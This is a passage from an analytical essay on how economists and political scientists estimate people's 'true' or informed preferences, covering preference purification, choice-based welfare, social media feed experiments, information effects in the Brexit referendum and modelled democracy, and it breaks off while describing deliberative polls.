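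In other cases, it is clear which choice is the mistake. Energy companies sell identical electricity on different tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest one when the tariffs are complicated. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same thing, so we can rank the tariffs by the size of the bill, whatever the customers think of them. We have no similar measure for ranking an apple and a Mars bar.

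### Purifying preferences

Many behavioural economists respond to such findings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and his co-authors call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They compare people's actual decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard is close to Harsanyi's definition of true preferences, but Thaler and Sunstein apply it to practical decisions, such as where a cafeteria should put the cake.

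Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to do this with numbers. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. His answers are inconsistent, so the doctor fits a model that allows for psychological biases, including a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. She then removes the biases from the model and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

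Suppose a treatment is equally likely to improve the patient's health by 10 points or reduce it by 6, and his answers imply that he weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. The two versions of the model value the treatment as follows:

*With the bias: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 6 = −1*

*Without the bias: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2*

The patient's own answers imply that he would refuse the treatment, but his purified answers imply that he would accept it. The result depends on whether we treat his dread of getting worse as an error or as part of what he cares about, which is a normative assumption that we can't derive from his answers.

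Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They doubt that this inner agent exists. To show why, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but this information may not determine which is better for him overall. If it does not, he can follow a slight inclination towards whatever is in front without making a mistake, and his choices will depend on the display just as Joe's do.

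If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit. That preference would be arbitrary, and it would be hard to argue that it had been latent in Joe.

Infante and his co-authors question whether the inner agent could be System 2, Kahneman's name for the slow, reflective part of the mind, which he contrasted with a fast, automatic System 1. They argue that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank every option by itself.

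Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone's purified preference is without supposing an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) describes Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it, and regrets her sugar binges as soon as they end. These facts suggest that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Beck develops the reply by separating two meanings of "rational". One concerns the process by which a person forms her preferences, and this meaning seems to require an inner agent. The other concerns only whether her attitudes fit together. Under this second meaning, her purified preferences could be those she would have if she met standards of consistency that she accepts, whether or not any part of her mind already meets them.

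Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, once corrected his own preferences in this way. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred 1 and 4, as many people do. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
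| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage concluded that the last 89 tickets should not affect his choice, because within each pair they pay the same whichever gamble he takes. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical. He kept his preference for Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

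Savage formed a considered preference by a standard he accepted, so Beck's kind of correction is possible without an inner agent. But as with the student's two bets, consistency alone did not determine which answer he should give up, so an economist could not have made the correction for him. The woman who binges on sugar is an easier case because she has told us which of her choices she regrets.

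### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a method that does not try to reconstruct latent preferences. They describe each choice by the set of options, *X*, and the ancillary conditions, *d*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect how a planner evaluates the options. The position of the cake on the counter is one example. If *C(X, d)* contains whatever the person is willing to choose under those conditions, she unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* when

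*y ∉ C(X, d)* for every relevant *X* and *d* in which both *x* and *y* are available.

An economist can say that *x* is better for someone than *y* if she never picks *y* when she could have had *x*. Suppose a woman values a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it. In both situations she would take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the economist can say which is better for her. At $5 she would take the money when choosing but keep the mug when selling, so the economist can't say which is better.

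Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never circular, however oddly people choose, provided the economist knows what they would choose from every finite set of options. But the ranking may leave many comparisons undecided, so they suggest discarding choices in which the person misunderstood what was available. For example, many American visitors to Britain are hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes from this that they wanted to be hit. On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and it conflicts with what she chooses when she understands them.

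Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from outside the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscience suggesting that drugs damage the system the brain uses to predict rewards, causing it to malfunction when an addict sees things he associates with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices he makes away from those things, such as a decision to commit himself in advance. The hungry workers, however, knew what a Mars bar was. Some people would say that they chose best just after lunch, when hunger was not clouding their judgement, and others that only a hungry person properly appreciates food. Without evidence of a misunderstanding, the method keeps both choices and ranks neither snack above the other.

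Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that most versions of preference purification fail. If latent preferences are actual mental states, people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If latent preferences are only what people would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. But she thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method can still work if we start from people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People may form a preference between an apple and another snack only when they have to choose, even if they cared about health all along. When those desires clearly favour the apple, they will choose it in any setting. When the desires are too vague to favour either snack, hunger or the display can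 determine the choice, and neither choice is a mistake.

The method still requires someone to decide when a person has misunderstood. Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* discusses an experiment by Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi on how people value investments. Suppose that Norma values an investment at $120 when she hears that it will pay $200 in ten years, but at only $90 when she hears that it is $100 earning 7.2% a year for ten years, which comes to almost the same amount. If she showed that she did not understand compound interest, the researchers would treat $120 as what the investment was really worth to her.

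Sugden objects that a final payment and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. Ordinary people do not work out the payment first and then decide what it is worth today, so failing a test of financial mathematics does not prove that Norma chose wrongly. A better test would ask her how much she expected to receive. Someone who forgot about compounding would say $172, which is a factual mistake. If she said $200 and still gave two different values, Sugden's objection would be much stronger.

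Thoma has a different worry about correcting such mistakes. Many liberals think we should respect people's judgements about what is ultimately good for them, even when those judgements are wrong. It is not obvious why we should have less respect for their judgements about how to achieve that good.

### Valuing opportunity instead

As an alternative, Sugden proposes that we stop ranking options on other people's behalf. *The opportunity criterion* (2004), where he first set out this idea, does not assume that people have coherent preferences. A cafeteria with both cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one with only fruit, whichever he takes and however the display affects him. Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, and nobody needs to know whether the money will go on a world cruise, social care or a home for stray dogs.

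The criterion also limits when a government may correct people's choices. Most customers would admit that they do not read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who made companies display the important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for cars partly by arguing that buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs, even when a label states them. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree. If they do not, he sees no way to justify the rules to them as correcting their mistakes.

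This avoids having to find out what Joe truly wants. For one person, it ranks a menu above any smaller menu that it contains, but it can't compare a menu of only cake with a menu of only fruit. Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo argue in *Taking psychology seriously* that the criterion is a step in the right direction but not enough, because people also care about feeling competent and in control. In their example, a hypermarket opens in a small town. A resident might want to avoid it because she fears what it will do to her tastes, but be unable to resist its prices. Sugden concedes that he had shown "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often people admit to such problems with self-control.

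### Informed buyers as a guide to others

A person can also make the same mistake every time. If a shopper always pays extra for branded aspirin because she thinks it is stronger, her preference will look as settled as that of a shopper who knows it is identical to the generic but likes the box. We can't tell them apart using Thoma's argument or a longer record of purchases unless we also have evidence of what they believe. When most of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest looking instead at otherwise similar people whose decisions are sound.

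*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) made this kind of comparison for products that are physically almost identical across brands. A shop's own version may cost only a third as much as the advertised one, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). The researchers combined records of household purchases with surveys of shoppers' occupations and how much they knew. When buying headache remedies, the average consumer chose a national brand over a store brand 26% of the time, but pharmacists did so only 9% of the time. For staples such as salt and sugar, the national-brand share of chefs' purchases was 12 percentage points lower than that of similar people who were not chefs.

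If everyone would buy like a pharmacist once they knew what pharmacists know, that knowledge would cut the branded share of the average consumer's headache remedy purchases by about two thirds, from 26% to 9%. But this assumes that pharmacists differ from other people only in their knowledge. They probably earn more than the average shopper, though this should make them less concerned about saving a few dollars. They may also have always been sceptical of advertising, or trust generic drugs because they handle them every day. The researchers can compare shoppers with similar incomes, but they cannot observe every such difference. Chefs also buy fewer branded versions of the products they know best, which makes it less likely that the result reflects something peculiar to pharmacists.

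The researchers then looked at 50 categories of health product and 241 of food and drink. Their results suggest that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizable share of what people pay extra for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. So people who pay more for a familiar food brand may simply like it.

Even the headache remedies are a complicated case, because believing in a brand may change how well it works. In 1981, Alan Branthwaite and Peter Cooper reported a trial in which 835 women took branded or unbranded tablets for their headaches, and the branded ones gave more relief. A pharmacist who knows the tablets are the same may get less relief from the brand. If so, her purchases show what a customer would want after losing the belief, but not whether the customer was wasting money while still believing in the brand.

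Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky avoided comparing different professions by choosing at random which buyers to inform. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), they gave a national sample of Americans $10 each to spend on light bulbs in an online experiment. Participants chose at a range of prices between incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent ones, which cost more to buy but use much less electricity. The researchers then told some participants how much each kind would cost to run, told the others something unrelated, and let everyone choose again. The information raised the average amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulbs by about $2.30.

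Because people were randomly assigned to learn about the running costs, the informed and uninformed groups should have had the same tastes on average. Asking each person twice also showed who had changed their mind. Allcott and Taubinsky had to assume that the lesson corrected people's beliefs and attention and did nothing else. Someone who switched to fluorescent bulbs because she thought the researchers approved of them would look the same in the data as someone who had learned that they were cheaper to run.

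Allcott and Taubinsky also had staff explain running costs to shoppers in a large retailer's stores, but the information had no statistically detectable effect on what the shoppers bought. Perhaps they already knew enough, or a brief conversation did not hold their attention. Many informed people still preferred incandescent bulbs, perhaps because they liked the light. The researchers concluded that a moderate subsidy for fluorescent bulbs might make buyers better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone did not justify banning incandescent bulbs.

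Both studies concern mistakes that information can correct. They help less when someone understands her options perfectly and still wishes she had chosen differently.

### Impulses and wishes online

Online platforms choose what to show largely by predicting what users will click on, watch or reply to. This treats a click as a revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user whose impulses can conflict with her reflective wishes. On reflection, she values each item until she has had enough, and would then rather do something else. But after every item there is some probability, *p*, that she continues to the next one on impulse, before she reflects.

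In a simplified version of the model, once she has had enough she will watch

*p / (1 − p)*

more videos on average. If *p* is 0.5, that is one extra video, and if *p* is 0.95, it is nineteen. Suppose a platform changes its selection and the average user goes from 11 videos to 29. She may have wanted 10 before and want 28 now, with one extra each time. Or she may still want only 10, and the new videos may be so hard to stop watching that she sees nineteen more. The total is the same in both cases, but only the first change serves her reflective wishes.

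In the model, the user can also foresee this and stay away from the platform. Someone who deletes an app may therefore have been one of its heaviest users, and may have left because she could not stop using it. The model shows that time spent cannot in general reveal what users reflectively want, but it does not estimate how often people's usage differs from what they reflectively want in practice. It also assumes that users' reflective preferences are the ones that count.

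In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for 806 users with the latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users said whether they wanted to see each tweet. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) reports that they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of political tweets in the chronological feed.

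This shows that the algorithm was partly failing to give people what they said they wanted. To conclude that it failed to give them what they really wanted, we would also have to assume that people's answers about a tweet reflect their real wishes better than whether they read or reply to it. That is plausible for someone who gets drawn into arguments and regrets them, but less so for someone who tells researchers she wants serious news because it sounds respectable. The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people less from the other political side. Someone who rejects a tweet after a few seconds' thought may not have considered whether she wants to hear only from people who agree with her.

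A more demanding test is whether people will restrict themselves. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and let some of them set daily limits on their apps, with no payment for doing so. On average, those offered the limits used social media and similar apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others. People who were happy with their usage would have little reason to set limits that blocked them later, so this is better evidence of a self-control problem than a complaint in a survey. It also suggests that Sugden was right to doubt his scepticism, because here people chose to have fewer opportunities.

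The researchers paid another group to use the apps less for about three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. The apps therefore seem to be habit-forming, and part of each day's recorded use results from earlier use. Using a model of habits and temptation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on treating what people want in advance as their real preference and their later scrolling as a departure from it. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave open which one is the real preference unless there was evidence that the users had misunderstood something. The experiment provides some evidence of this, since participants did not fully anticipate their own lack of self-control.

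Even someone with perfect self-control may use a platform that she wishes did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this with college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). The students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if others kept using it. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. A record of their daily use would show only that they preferred being on TikTok to being left out. The researchers told students that their choices might be carried out, but the students still had to imagine a month in which nobody around them used the app.

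Field experiments have shown that a feed can also change the people whose clicks it learns from. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. Changing how many of these posts people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

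*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved some of their political opinions to the right. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

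By the end of the experiment, the first group were following different accounts and had different opinions, so their later clicks are poor evidence of what they had wanted at the start. Engagement alone would suggest that they preferred the algorithm. The researchers could detect the change because they had assigned feeds at random and asked about opinions as well as recording clicks. They could not tell whether the users had learned something they would stand by or drifted into views they would reject if they knew how they had come to hold them.

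## Statistical estimates of what an informed public would want

Economists used pharmacists' purchases to estimate what other shoppers would buy if they knew more about headache remedies. Political scientists similarly use the opinions of well-informed voters to estimate what other voters would want if they knew more. An information effect is the difference between the opinions a public reports and those a statistical model estimates it would report if informed. In *As We Like It*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) define the "will of the people" as the preferences people would report if they were better informed, a view they share with Harsanyi. If they are right, a large information effect suggests that an election may have failed to express what the voters wanted.

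### How the method works

Researchers estimate an information effect in four steps:

1. They score each person in a survey on factual questions about politics.
2. They fit a model of how likely someone is to hold an opinion, given her score and characteristics such as age, income and education.
3. They set everyone's score to the maximum, leave the other characteristics unchanged, and use the model to predict each person's opinion.
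4. They average the predictions and compare the result with what people actually said or how they voted.

In *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?* (2021), the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij compares the third step to an imaginary pill that makes people informed but changes nothing else about them.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on whether to build a tram line:

| | Number of people | Support for the tram |
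|---|---|---|
| Informed renters | 100 | 70% |
| Other renters | 500 | 40% |
| Informed homeowners | 300 | 30% |
| Other homeowners | 100 | 20% |

The tram gets 380 votes, or 38%, and loses. If all 600 renters voted like the informed renters, and all 400 homeowners like the informed homeowners, its support would be

*0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%*.

The information effect is 16 points, and the tram wins. Counting only the informed people's votes would give the tram 40%, because three quarters of them own their homes. The method corrects for this by counting renters in proportion to their share of the town's population.

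### Elections and opinion polls

Many political scientists used to think that voters' ignorance did little harm because voters could rely on shortcuts. Samuel Popkin gives the example of President Ford, who bit into a tamale in 1976 without removing the husk. Popkin thought Mexican Americans could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford would not understand their concerns. If such shortcuts lead people to vote as they would if informed, information effects should be close to zero.

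In 1996, Larry Bartels estimated how fully informed voters would have voted in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He later wrote in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Many individual errors cancelled out, however. Democrats did almost two percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and incumbents almost five, but the winner of each election would have been the same.

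Information can move votes in more directions when there are more parties. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) summarises several studies of multiparty elections. André Blais and colleagues found that information would have had an average effect of 2.3 percentage points in six Canadian elections, and would probably have changed the outcome of one. Henrik Oscarsson found that informed voters in six Swedish elections would have given the right-wing parties 2.7 points more on average, and would probably have changed the outcome twice. Yosef Bhatti found an average effect of 3.5 points in European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, though support for two parties changed by more than ten.

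Scott Althaus applied the method to opinions about policy. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he used American surveys from 1988 and 1992 to argue that polls misrepresent the public partly because some groups know much more about politics than others. In a 2003 book, he found an average shift of 6.5 points in collective opinion across all the questions he studied. Individual opinions changed by an average of 12.8 points, but these changes partly cancelled out because people moved in opposite directions. An informed public would have been less conservative on the environment and equal rights, for example, but more conservative about the proper limits of government.

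### The 2016 referendum on the EU

In 2016, 51.9% of voters in the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimated how an informed public would have voted, using data on 2,067 people interviewed for the British Election Study in 2017. Interviewers asked them whether six statements were true, such as "Polling stations close at 10 pm on election day" and "The number of Members of Parliament is about 100". About a quarter of them counted as fully informed.

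Informed people tend to be richer and better educated, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose knowledge was unusual for someone like them. An informed person who had left school early, for example, counted for more than an informed graduate. Their main model put informed support for Leave at 41.3%, or 42.2% when they also held party loyalty constant, and either figure would have reversed the result.

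*Political Knowledge*, a later paper by Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), used a survey of 30,842 people from March 2019 and found a shift towards Remain of only 4.3 points. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. The 2023 paper measured the shift from the official result, in which Remain had 48.1%, while the 2024 paper measured it from the votes that people in the survey reported, which its figures imply were about 52% for Remain. The 2024 model's prediction for an informed public was therefore about 56% for Remain, not very far from the 58.7% in the earlier paper.

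The 2017 survey also contained too many Remain voters. Before any weighting, 902 people said they had voted Remain and 893 Leave, so about 2 of the 10.6 points may have nothing to do with knowledge. Unlike the 2019 analysis, the 2023 models included people who had not voted, used all six questions rather than four, and added religion, social class and marital status to the characteristics held constant.

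Ahlstrom-Vij had also analysed the 2017 survey in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, comparing his predictions with the votes people reported. The estimates vary considerably:

| Survey | Held constant | Compared with | Shift to Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Demographics | Official result | 10.6 points |
| 2017 | Demographics and party loyalty | Official result | 9.7 points |
| 2017 | Demographics | Reported votes | 6.3 points |
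| 2017 | Demographics, party loyalty and union membership | Reported votes | 5.1 points |
| 2017 | The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | Reported votes | 2.5 points |
| 2019 | Demographics | Reported votes | 4.3 points |

All six estimates favour Remain. But adding the smallest shift to the official result would give Remain just 50.6%, so the winner could depend on which attitudes the researcher holds constant. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks authoritarian attitudes should be allowed to vary, because becoming informed early in life may affect whether people develop them. That is plausible, but the estimate would then describe someone who had grown up with different attitudes, rather than the actual voter with a few mistakes corrected.

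### Would you agree with informed people like you?

The method assumes that if you were informed, you would probably hold the same opinions as informed people who share your characteristics. This assumption can be wrong when those people differ from you in ways the survey did not measure.

Suppose that 80% of informed renters in the town with the tram have no car, compared with 20% of other renters. Suppose also that 80% of renters without a car and 30% of renters with a car want the tram, whatever they know about it. Support will then be 70% among informed renters and 40% among the others, as in the table, although knowledge does not change any renter's vote. If knowledge does change the homeowners' votes, informing the whole town would raise support from 38% to 39%, not to 54%.

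A researcher who thinks of cars can ask about them, but it is harder to measure everything else that might make someone follow politics, such as curiosity, trust in institutions or a sense of civic duty. Any of these might also affect how that person votes.

It is hard to decide whether to control for party loyalty, because it could be a cause of political knowledge or an effect of it. If learning what the parties stand for leads people to switch parties, controlling for party hides part of the effect of knowledge. But if party loyalty makes people follow politics and also determines their vote, not controlling for it makes knowledge look more important than it is. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave party loyalty out, but also reports results with it included. For the referendum, the choice changes the estimate by only about a percentage point.

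Information may also affect people differently depending on what they value. Bartels had attributed the strong support for President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut entirely to "simple ignorance", because better-informed people were less likely to favour it. He had assumed that knowledge would move Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. In *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant"?*, Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2005) analysed the same survey separately for each party. Among Republicans, support rose from 89% of those with average or low knowledge to 96% of those with very high knowledge. Among Democrats, it fell from roughly half to a little over a third.

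The 2023 referendum models also estimate a single effect of knowledge on voting Leave, and a single effect on voting Remain, for all voters. If information made left-wing people keener to remain and right-wing people keener to leave, the models could estimate the country's informed vote roughly correctly but get the informed vote of both groups wrong.

### What the questions measure

Arthur Lupia has also argued that the knowledge questions are elitist, because they reflect what academics, journalists and political insiders think is important. He asked what good it does an ordinary citizen to know the name of the Chief Justice. None of the six statements in the referendum study was about the EU.

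Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions only have to indicate wider knowledge, much as a symptom helps a doctor diagnose an illness. People who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Those who do well on short tests also take part in politics more, and interviewers rate them as better informed.

This is a good defence of the questions as a test, but it makes the imaginary pill harder to understand. Telling someone how many MPs there are will not change her mind about Europe. The model must be estimating the effect of everything that usually goes with knowing such facts. This probably includes knowledge about the EU, but may also include reading certain newspapers and having friends who read them.

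It may even include dogmatism. The philosopher Michael Hannon points to evidence that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to reason in favour of their own side. Ahlstrom-Vij answers with a simulation in which uninformed people believe everything they hear, while informed people believe only what comes from their own party. If 30 of 100 claims are true, believing them all adds 40 more falsehoods than truths, while believing a random half adds about 20 more. Dogmatism therefore limits the damage when most claims are false, but it halves what people learn when most are true, and rejecting half of all claims at random would work just as well. The simulation does not show that a dogmatic person's preferences are closer to what she truly wants.

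Robert Erikson raised doubts about Althaus's results. Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes a passage in which he notes that full information would make the public more favourable to free markets and less favourable to government services, but also more favourable to taxation. The poor would move furthest to the right on redistribution, so the classes would disagree less. The post's author suspects that political scientists distrust these results because they dislike them. A better reason for distrust is that the few poor people who score highly on political knowledge may be unusual. If so, the model could make the classes look more alike by treating these people as typical of the poor.

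A small information effect is not necessarily reassuring either. In American surveys from 2004 to 2016, Ahlstrom-Vij found that the effects shrank on immigration, gun laws and same-sex adoption. He took this as evidence that people were relying less on facts. If so, more information would leave their preferences unchanged only because they had stopped responding to it. But the share of people who counted as informed also rose from 11% to 47%. Even if information had the same effect on each uninformed person as before, the total effect would fall by about 40% because there were fewer people left to inform.

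### Modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij has proposed using such estimates to decide elections, a system he calls modelled democracy. Instead of marking a ballot, everyone would give an interview about their political preferences, their circumstances and what they know. A model would then estimate how they would have voted if informed. Officials could average several reasonable models to reduce the influence of any one. He calls the proposal radical, controversial and incomplete, and claims only that it deserves further study.

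Estimating informed preferences is attractive mainly because it addresses ignorance without taking the vote away from anyone. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and Jason Brennan has defended restricting the vote to competent citizens. Both proposals would favour groups that are already privileged. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen argue that ordinary elections favour these groups too, because privileged people are better informed and so more likely to vote for what they really want. Estimating everyone's informed preferences could therefore treat people more equally than counting votes does.

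The tram example shows a problem with this argument. The 54% estimate depends only on how many renters and homeowners there are and how the informed members of each group voted. The 600 uninformed people could all change their votes without affecting the result. In models that assume knowledge has the same effect on every group, uninformed people's votes have some influence because they help show how the groups differ. But a renter who learned that her vote counted mainly as evidence about other renters could fairly say that she had lost her vote.

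Ahlstrom-Vij might answer that her real preference still counts, even if her stated one does not. He defends this with an argument from regret. Suppose a voter supports a policy to reduce immigration because she believes it will help the economy, and then learns that it will do harm. She will be more troubled by her own vote than by a stranger's identical vote. He thinks this is because she acted against what she really preferred. But she might be more troubled simply because she is responsible only for her own vote. And if she had wanted less immigration for its own sake, learning about the economy might give her nothing to regret.

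He argues that the proposal isn't paternalistic, because votes affect other people. That justifies asking more of voters than of someone choosing a career, but it doesn't show that using a model to represent them is legitimate.

The philosopher David Estlund's worry about unknown bias seems to me the most serious. Something that goes with being informed may distort the results, and it would be reasonable to reject a political system for that reason. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that researchers can add any factor a critic names to their model, and that if the mere possibility of an unnamed one were enough to reject a system, no election would be legitimate, because ordinary elections can also go wrong in unknown ways. But officials can recount ballots and voters can say whether their choice was recorded correctly, while nobody can check a model's estimate against the votes of an informed public that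 does not exist.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen suggest a more modest use, in which a large information effect would make politicians more cautious about claiming to know the will of the people. A government could then give people better information and ask them again. The decision would remain with the voters, including those who learned the facts and still disagreed with the model's estimate.

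## Experiments that give people information

Experimenters can inform people and then ask what they want, instead of using a statistical model to estimate what they would want if they knew more. Experimenters who choose at random whom to inform, as in the light bulb experiment, do not need to assume that a renter who ignores politics would, if informed, think like one who follows it. The information in these experiments ranges from one sentence in a survey to a long weekend of briefings and discussion.

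### Single facts

Martin Gilens, in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), told some people in an American survey a single fact about a policy. Those who learned that the crime rate had been falling became less keen to spend more on prisons, and those who learned how little of the federal budget goes on foreign aid became less keen to cut aid. The facts had most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics in general. The statistical models treat people with high scores on general questions as fully informed, but if one more fact can change these people's minds, their opinions are an imperfect guide to what an informed public would want.

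Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton and colleagues had more mixed results in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015). They used online surveys to show Americans how unequal incomes had become. People who saw this were much more concerned about inequality, but their views on most taxes and benefits hardly changed. Support for the estate tax, however, more than doubled among people who learned how few estates pay it.

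The difference may come from the beliefs behind each preference. Someone who opposes the estate tax because she thinks it will fall on her parents' house loses that reason when she learns that it won't. But learning that incomes are very unequal may not end someone's opposition to higher taxes if she expects the government to waste the money. Kuziemko and her co-authors found that low trust in government partly explained their results.

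A belief can also change a lot without changing a choice, as a model in Lin and Tung (2026), *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, helps to show. Suppose a woman thinks that a vaccine is 70% effective and then reads a report that puts the figure at 90%. If she follows Bayes's rule, her estimate changes by

*(s − μ) / (1 + γ)*,

where *μ* is her original estimate, *s* is the figure in the report, and *γ* is the variance of the report's figure divided by the variance of her original belief. If she is equally unsure of both, *γ* is 1 and her estimate rises to 80%. If she was surer of her own view, so that *γ* is 3, it rises only to 75%. In either case, she will still prefer a rival vaccine that she thinks is 85% effective.

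Lin and Tung tested how people respond to information they would not have looked for. In November 2021, they asked 1,066 people in Taiwan to rank five COVID-19 vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each, and to say how many of their top three they wanted to read about. They then randomly gave people either the reports they had asked for or other reports. Most people asked about vaccines they already knew well and believed to be effective. People also changed their beliefs more after reading a report they had chosen, even after accounting for how much it differed from their earlier beliefs.

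Receiving a report they had chosen raised people's preference for that vaccine by 2.77 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on how many weeks they would wait to get it. Lin and Tung recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and 43% of them were under 25, so other groups might respond differently. Still, the result raises a difficulty for theories of fully informed preference, because if people respond less to facts they did not ask for, giving someone all the facts may lead to different preferences than letting them investigate for themselves.

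Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart review experiments that give people information in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (2023). They recommend measuring beliefs as well as preferences, because if a preference stays the same, the fact may have been irrelevant or people may not have believed it. They also suggest asking again later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the first, to see whether any change lasts and to make it harder for people to give the answer they think the researchers want.

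### Decision aids for patients

Decision aids, such as booklets and videos, set out a patient's treatment options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and help the patient work out how much each of these matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 people and 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were also nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and less likely to leave the decision to their doctor.

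In 21 of the trials, researchers measured whether people's choices matched their informed values. People who used decision aids were 75% more likely to choose in line with those values. For example, if 40 out of 100 patients would make a matching choice with usual care, 70 would with an aid. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderately certain.

This does not show how many patients changed their minds, although it sounds like a direct measure of considered preferences. A patient counts as making an informed choice if she understands the options and chooses in line with her values. A woman who would have chosen surgery anyway may therefore count as a success if an aid teaches her about the risks and she still chooses surgery.

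Decision aids do change some choices. The 2017 edition of the review found that men who used them were about 12% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. The aids made little difference to most other screening choices.

The 2024 review also found no difference in how much people later regretted their decisions. The aids may still have helped people choose better, because people don't regret mistakes they never discover. For example, a man who never learns that he could have avoided an operation has no reason to regret having it.

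### How a deliberative poll works

Patients can at least ask their doctor questions. Most people who answer opinion polls have had little reason to study the subject, because one vote among millions is unlikely to affect the result. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what a public would think if it did study the subject. It usually works like this:

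1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public before giving them any information.
2. A committee of people with opposing views checks briefing materials that set out arguments for and against each proposal.
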